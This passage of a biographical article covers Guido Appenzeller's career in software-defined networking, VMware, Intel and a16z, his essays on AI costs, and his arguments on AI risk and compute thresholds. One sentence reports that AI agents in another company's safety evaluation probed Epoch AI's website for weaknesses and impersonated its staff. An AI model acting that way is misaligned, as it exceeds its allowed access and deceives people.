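Casado had co-founded Nicira in 2009 with McKeown and others. Nicira also used software to control networks, but it built overlays, virtual networks that run on servers and leave the physical network unchanged. Many companies divide each server into virtual machines, which share the hardware but behave like separate computers. When a virtual machine sends a packet to one on another server, a software switch on the first server looks up which server the destination is on. It wraps the packet in a second one addressed to that server and adds a tag for the virtual network. The physical switches deliver the outer packet like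 any other. The second server unwraps it and uses the tag to find the right recipient.

Casado explained at one of the 2010 meetings that the overlay has to choose the right tunnel between servers but does not have to control which path the packets take. An operator can therefore move a virtual machine to another server without reconfiguring the physical switches. But software that does not control the path cannot steer traffic around a congested link.

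VMware, the leading maker of software for virtual machines, bought Nicira for $1.26 billion in the summer of 2012. Siegel and Rosenthal describe the purchase as Big Switch's first major setback, because its plans had relied on a partnership with VMware.

Big Switch released its first commercial products that November: a controller, a monitoring tool called Big Tap, and Big Virtual Switch, which created virtual networks. The company had also published an open-source controller, Floodlight. More than two dozen suppliers supported the launch, including Microsoft, Dell and Arista, but Big Switch had few customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Big Switch Turns On an Entire Industry* (2012).

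Appenzeller said Big Virtual Switch could fit up to 50% more virtual machines into a rack of 40 servers and save as much as $500,000 in equipment. If 40 servers could do the work of 60, that would save $25,000 for each of the 20 servers a customer no longer had to buy. These were the seller's best-case figures, and the announcement included no customer results.

### The break with OpenDaylight and a new direction

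In April 2013 Big Switch joined Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, VMware and others in OpenDaylight, an open-source project to build a common controller. Big Switch planned to contribute controller code, network overlays and other software, according to the Linux Foundation's *Industry Leaders Collaborate on OpenDaylight Project*. The company left the project two months later.

Big Switch and Cisco had both offered their controllers, and the project decided to combine them. Big Switch accepted the combination but objected to starting from Cisco's abstraction layer, which sits between OpenFlow and the rest of the controller. Light Reading's *Big Switch Pulls Back from OpenDaylight* reported that the company wanted something more neutral. According to Silicon UK's *Big Switch Exits OpenDaylight SDN Group*, Appenzeller wrote in a blog post on 5 June that the decision confirmed his company's fear that large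 manufacturers would run the project in their own interest.

David Meyer of Brocade, a member of OpenDaylight's board, replied that the community had compared the code on its merits, as open-source projects should. Banks thought Cisco had squeezed Big Switch out, but noted that the company had joined a bit late (*Big Switch Leaves OpenDaylight, Touts White-Box Future*, 2013). The project had not rejected Big Switch's code, but the abstraction layer mattered more than most components because other parts of the controller would depend on it. Appenzeller had defended OpenFlow's independence from manufacturers on similar grounds in 2010.

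The company now concentrated on software for bare-metal or "white-box" switches, unbranded hardware that customers could buy separately. In September 2013 Forster explained the change to Internet News (*Big Switch Switches SDN Direction*, 2013). The original plan had three layers, with switches at the bottom, a controller above them and applications on top. Getting them to work together had been "very difficult". With white-box switches, Big Switch could supply the software in the switch as well as the controller.

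Appenzeller stepped down as chief executive that November, and Douglas Murray later held the post, according to Bizety. Big Switch raised another $48.5 million in January 2016, for a total of $94 million, as Converge Digest reported. Arista, one of the suppliers that had backed the 2012 launch, bought the company in 2020.

### Why the two companies fared differently

The FlowVisor results support Forster's technical explanation. Switches that all supported OpenFlow still differed in what their hardware could do, and their processors were easy to overload. Nicira avoided most of these problems by working in software on servers. Google ran the network between its own sites on OpenFlow, but it had engineers who worked on the protocol with Stanford. Big Switch had to make its software work with equipment its customers and partners chose.

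The technical explanation is incomplete, though, because Big Switch also sold virtual networks. Access to customers probably mattered at least as much. After the purchase, VMware owned Nicira's technology and already supplied the software that ran many customers' virtual machines. Big Switch now had to compete with a company it had hoped to partner with. Siegel and Rosenthal also describe internal turmoil and the loss of key staff over the next 18 months.

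VMware paid the $1.26 billion before Big Switch's first commercial products were on the market, so the price reflects what VMware expected from the technology and is not a good measure of which design sold better.

### VMware and NSX

In 2014 Appenzeller joined VMware to work on NSX, the product line that grew out of the company's purchase of Nicira. NSX provides switches, routers and firewalls as software. An administrator can create a network for a group of virtual machines much as they would create the machines themselves. The firewall can run on every server, so it can check traffic that passes between virtual machines without ever reaching a firewall at the edge of the data center.

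Casado ran VMware's networking and security business. Appenzeller was its chief technology strategy officer, and his job included presenting the strategy to the industry and bringing products to market. He later became chief technology officer for cloud and networking and helped define VMware's plans for customers who used several cloud providers.

a16z says he "was part of the team that grew NSX to a $1 billion product line". That is a modest claim, and the timing makes it plausible. By the end of 2015, sales under Casado had reached an annual rate of $600 million, and the number of paying customers had risen sixfold in three years. Casado then left for a16z, while Appenzeller stayed until 2019. He was therefore there for part of the early growth and for whatever followed, but a company-wide sales figure cannot show how much his strategy work contributed.

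### Intel and infrastructure processing units

In 2021 Appenzeller became chief technology officer of Intel's Data Platforms Group, responsible for technical direction across its data-centre products. He argued publicly for infrastructure processing units (IPUs), chips that take network and storage work off a server's main processor.

The overlays Appenzeller had worked on at VMware use processor time that a cloud provider could otherwise rent out. When a server runs an overlay in software, its main processor has to look up, wrap and unwrap packets and apply firewall rules, often while encrypting data and handling storage as well. An infrastructure processing unit (IPU) sits between the server and the network and does these tasks with its own processor cores and dedicated circuits, leaving the main processor free for customers' programs.

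It also separates the provider's software from the customer's. A customer can have full use of the main processor while the provider controls the network from the IPU, so an attacker who takes over the main processor does not automatically control the network software. The server doesn't need its own disks, because the IPU can make storage elsewhere in the data centre appear local.

Whether an IPU pays for itself depends on how much processor time it frees. A large cloud provider that runs overlays, encryption and remote storage on every server has much more to gain than a company whose servers do little of this work.

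## Investing at a16z and public views on AI

Appenzeller probably joined a16z as an adviser in 2022 and became a partner between September 2023 and May 2024. The Org dates his partnership to October 2022, but the private equity firm Hg still introduced him as a special adviser in its September 2023 podcast *LLM AI, the fourth pillar of software*. Notes for a May 2024 episode, collected by My Podcast Data, list him as a partner.

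Appenzeller belongs to the firm's infrastructure team, which Casado leads. It invests in the technology that other software depends on, such as chips, cloud services, AI models and programmers' tools. Dotan (2026) interviewed Casado for *A16z's Martin Casado* in August 2026, just after two of the team's companies, Cursor and OpenRouter, had found buyers within four days of each other. Cursor is an AI coding tool. OpenRouter gives programmers access to many AI models through one service, and it returned more than 50 times the firm's money in two years. Casado called individual investors' claims to deals "a historical relic". He said he had worked on almost 200 deals, and that other people had been essential to every one he could think of.

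The same caution applies to the investment announcements that a16z lists under Appenzeller's name. Nexthop AI, the company closest to his earlier career, makes network switches for very large data centres. Mirelo's models generate sound for silent video, and Unconventional is designing computers that would run AI on much less electricity. Appenzeller had told Hg in 2023 that a single high-end AI server could need more power than a whole rack in an older data centre. He also thought Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would be hard to displace because so much software was written for its products.

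### Who profits from AI, and what computing costs

In January 2023, Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado published *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*, which divided the market into applications, models and infrastructure. Several applications had reached $100 million in annualised revenue within a year of launch. But application and model companies spent much of their revenue on computing, so the three concluded that infrastructure suppliers were keeping most of the money, though they saw no lasting barrier to competition in any part of the market.

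Appenzeller repeated that last point to Hg. He estimated that Meta had spent a few million dollars training Llama 2, one of the best open models of the time. Most training data was public. He expected success to depend on good teams and fast execution, as in the rest of the software industry.

The three also wrote *Navigating the High Cost of AI Compute* (2023), a guide to estimating the bill. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens:

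6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

Dividing the amount of computation by the speed of the chips gives the time needed, and multiplying that time by the chips' rental price gives the cost. Running a trained model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model a tenth of the size needs about a tenth of the computation.

*The Trillion Dollar AI Software Development Stack* (2025), which Appenzeller wrote with Yoko Li of a16z, estimates that about 30 million software developers each produce $100,000 of value a year, or $3 trillion in total. AI would add another $3 trillion a year only if it doubled their output, which Appenzeller and Li thought the best tools could do. This is an investor's estimate of a market opportunity and does not measure what the tools have achieved.

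### LLMflation

Appenzeller's best-known essay on AI economics, *Welcome to LLMflation* (2024), is about inference cost, the price of running a trained model. AI companies usually quote it per million tokens. Comparing average prices from different years is not very informative because the models have also improved, so the essay fixes a level of performance and finds the cheapest model that reached it each month.

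He measured performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and took old prices from the Internet Archive. Where a company charged different rates for input and output, he averaged them. He included only models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and versions of Meta's Llama run by other companies.

In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only model with a score of 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the cheapest model with that score was Llama 3.2 3B, at $0.06. The price had fallen by a factor of 1,000, or tenfold a year. GPT-4 was the first model to reach a score of 83, in March 2023. The price at that score fell by a factor of 62 in about 20 months, or roughly twelvefold a year.

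Appenzeller gave six reasons for the fall. Chips had improved, and models could run on less precise numbers, which take less work to process. Programmers had found ways to reduce computation and memory traffic. Smaller models had caught up with larger ones because developers trained them on more text, and developers had become better at refining a model after its initial training. Several companies could offer the same open model, which reduced profit margins. He warned that the fall might slow. For instance, moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers makes a chip at least four times as productive, but few bits are left to remove.

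Appenzeller illustrated the new prices with the example of a person who talks for ten hours a day, all year. At 10,000 words an hour, that person would speak 36.5 million words, which a model as capable as GPT-3 could process for about $2.

The main weakness is that a developer can train a model on MMLU questions, deliberately or by accident, so a small model may match GPT-3's score on the exam without being as useful. Appenzeller acknowledged this, and acknowledged that some companies had given their models worked examples before the questions. He still had "no question" that costs were falling tenfold a year. That was too confident for a trend drawn from one exam, but later work with more benchmarks found much the same rate.

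In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI published the most thorough comparison, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). It tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Prices fell by about 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

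Roodman and Bye measured cost per question, whereas Appenzeller measured cost per token and left out results from models that reasoned step by step. The difference matters because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Roodman and Bye also found that the price of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

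Other methods show a much slower fall. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, adjusted them for quality, and found that they roughly halved each year. The gap is probably due partly to Zhu covering the whole market, while Appenzeller and Epoch followed the cheapest model at each performance level. When Zhu excluded contaminated benchmarks, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated annual price change shifted by about two thirds of its value. A benchmark can therefore be good enough to rank models and still give the wrong rate of price decline.

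Lower prices have not reduced the total bill. Zhu found that the cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a fixed level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while the newest models became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run. Appenzeller had noticed at the start of this trend that o1, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch.

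Demand has grown too. If a price falls to a tenth and customers buy twenty times as much, they spend twice as much. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That spending covers both training and inference, and its growth counts against Appenzeller's 2023 view that training costs were "not a big moat", at least for companies that want to build the most capable models.

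### AI risk and open source

Appenzeller told Hg in September 2023 that fear of AI taking over the world was "a category error", like fearing a toaster. He described a model as a tool that turns an input into an output, with nothing alive in it. He said this might change, but found it hard to reason about a threat from something that did not yet exist.

The usual argument for takeover risk requires only a system, living or not, that can plan, act through other software and pursue a goal its makers did not intend. A toaster can do none of these things, so the comparison assumes that AI can't either, which is the point in dispute.

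In late 2025 he gave a more practical argument to Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*. He said models needed constant supervision and could work alone for a few minutes or hours on very simple tasks. Models can now do more than that, but they still need supervision. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including two leading ones, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But a system can cause trouble well before it can replace a worker. A month earlier, AI agents in another company's safety evaluation had probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data.

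He also doubted that models could help someone make a biological weapon. He told Perault that models "can't really innovate", so any information they gave was probably already on the internet, where a Google search would find it. The claim about innovation was doubtful even then, because Google DeepMind had announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, had found a way to multiply certain small matrices in fewer steps than any known method. Models could also help with information that is already online, since a person with little training may be unable to find, combine and apply it, and can't use a search engine to diagnose a failed experiment.

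Appenzeller wants American companies to release open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. He told Perault that in some areas the best ones now came from China, and that American releases had slowed partly because companies feared lawsuits. He offered no evidence for this. In 2023 he had given Hg a commercial explanation for a similar change, saying that OpenAI stopped publishing the details of its models once large amounts of money were involved. Both explanations could be true, but the commercial motive would remain if the legal risk disappeared.

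His preferred policy has changed little since 2023. He thinks governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. He told Perault that this approach already works for sexual images of children, because the law forbids them whatever tool produced them and nearly every image-generation site filters its output. In 2023 he also suggested a learning period like the one the United States gave private spaceflight, when officials approved individual launches before writing general rules. Supporters of earlier regulation reply that a law on use applies after the harm is done, and that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

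### Compute thresholds and SB 1047

A compute threshold applies legal duties to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Lawmakers use it to regulate the most capable models and exempt the rest.

| Measure | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | In force |
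| California's SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations and a cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Law since September 2025 |

SB 1047 would have required developers of such models to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Developers could have been liable if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes him asking "whether we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

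Brice (2024) reports in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* that Casado was among the bill's most forceful opponents. Appenzeller himself has said little publicly about the bill. He mentioned "a draft in California" to Perault a year after the veto, and his arguments concern thresholds in general. Most of them appear in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), published in May 2025.

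a16z has a stake in the outcome because it invests in companies that such laws might cover. Appenzeller told Perault that he hears in board meetings about their difficulties with regulation. *The Little Tech Agenda*, by the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), calls bad government policies the greatest threat to startups. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, an article by Johnston (2026) for a group critical of the firm, reports that a16z also helped launch a $100 million political fund. These are reasons to check Appenzeller's factual claims carefully, but they do not show whether his arguments are right.

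He argues first that any fixed number is "a time bomb" because chips keep getting faster. Nvidia's H100, he said, performs about four quadrillion operations a second, a thousand times more than an AI chip from ten years earlier. (He put the gain since Intel's first processor at about 10 million times, but it is 40 billion when calculated from his own figures.) One H100 would need roughly 790 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. If chips improved a thousandfold again, one chip could do it in under ten months, and eventually a hobbyist's computer would exceed that threshold.

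This is a good objection to a threshold based on compute alone, but it fails against SB 1047, which also required a cost above $100 million. In 2024 the two limits were close together, since reaching the compute limit of 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million with chips that performed 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour. As computing became cheaper, a model of that size would have fallen below the cost limit and the law would no longer have covered it.

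The second argument is that nobody can say what a model cost when several companies helped build it. Suppose one company spends $40 million on initial training and another spends $10 million improving the result. Appenzeller and Perault ask whether the second company's model cost $10 million or $50 million. Their real example is a small model that DeepSeek made by training a version of Meta's Llama on the output of DeepSeek's own larger model. That last step probably cost under $1,000, but all the research behind it at DeepSeek and Meta cost roughly $1 billion.

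SB 1047 addressed much of this. It counted only the market price of the computing used for training, not salaries or earlier research. A company that adapted someone else's covered model became responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million on the adaptation. Most startups of the kind Appenzeller described, which adapt an open model for lawyers, would have spent less than that. The problem is harder under a rule that adds up a company's spending over several years, such as the New York bill Perault raised with him.

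Appenzeller's third argument is about startups that do train large models. Some have seven people, most with computer science doctorates and none with legal training. Such a team may raise more than $100 million and spend most of it on computing, and he said some of a16z's companies had reached $100 million in training costs within a year. He argues that an outside audit, which Google could hand to its lawyers, would slow these startups down badly. A company able to spend $100 million on one model can afford a compliance officer, but that doesn't address the delay, which matters more in what he calls a foot race. Transformer also points out that thresholds reduce the burden of regulation. Without one, the same duties could fall on much smaller developers.

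He also denies that a model's size indicates how dangerous it is, since a small model trained specifically on one subject, such as rockets, can hold more knowledge of it than a large general one. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but consider it the best available way to choose which models to examine more closely, because it correlates with capability and regulators can estimate it before training begins. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes a similar legal case, but notes that performance sometimes jumps unexpectedly.

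Some evidence supports Appenzeller here. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini got much of their ability from reasoning at length before answering, and Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* says SB 1047 would probably have covered neither. A compute threshold can work as a first filter if officials keep revising it, but it will miss some capable models.

Finally, he argues that people with bad intentions could download a Chinese or European model, so American rules would burden American companies for little benefit. This argument is persuasive for abilities that open models already have, but weaker for the most capable models, which are American and cannot be downloaded.

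Appenzeller and Perault prefer a cutoff based on revenue, because a company with large sales can pay for lawyers. They suggested a cutoff as high as the $550 billion in an earlier competition bill, and thought the $100 billion in a Texas proposal would also separate startups from large companies. Either figure would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Revenue also doesn't indicate whether a developer has a dangerous model that it has not yet sold.

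By the time of the interview with Perault, SB 53 had set its revenue threshold at $500 million. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but drops SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement. Appenzeller thought companies with about $500 million in revenue could usually handle the requirements, though he knew of one with only tens of employees that had reached that annual rate after 15 months of sales. SB 53 would cover such a company only if it also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
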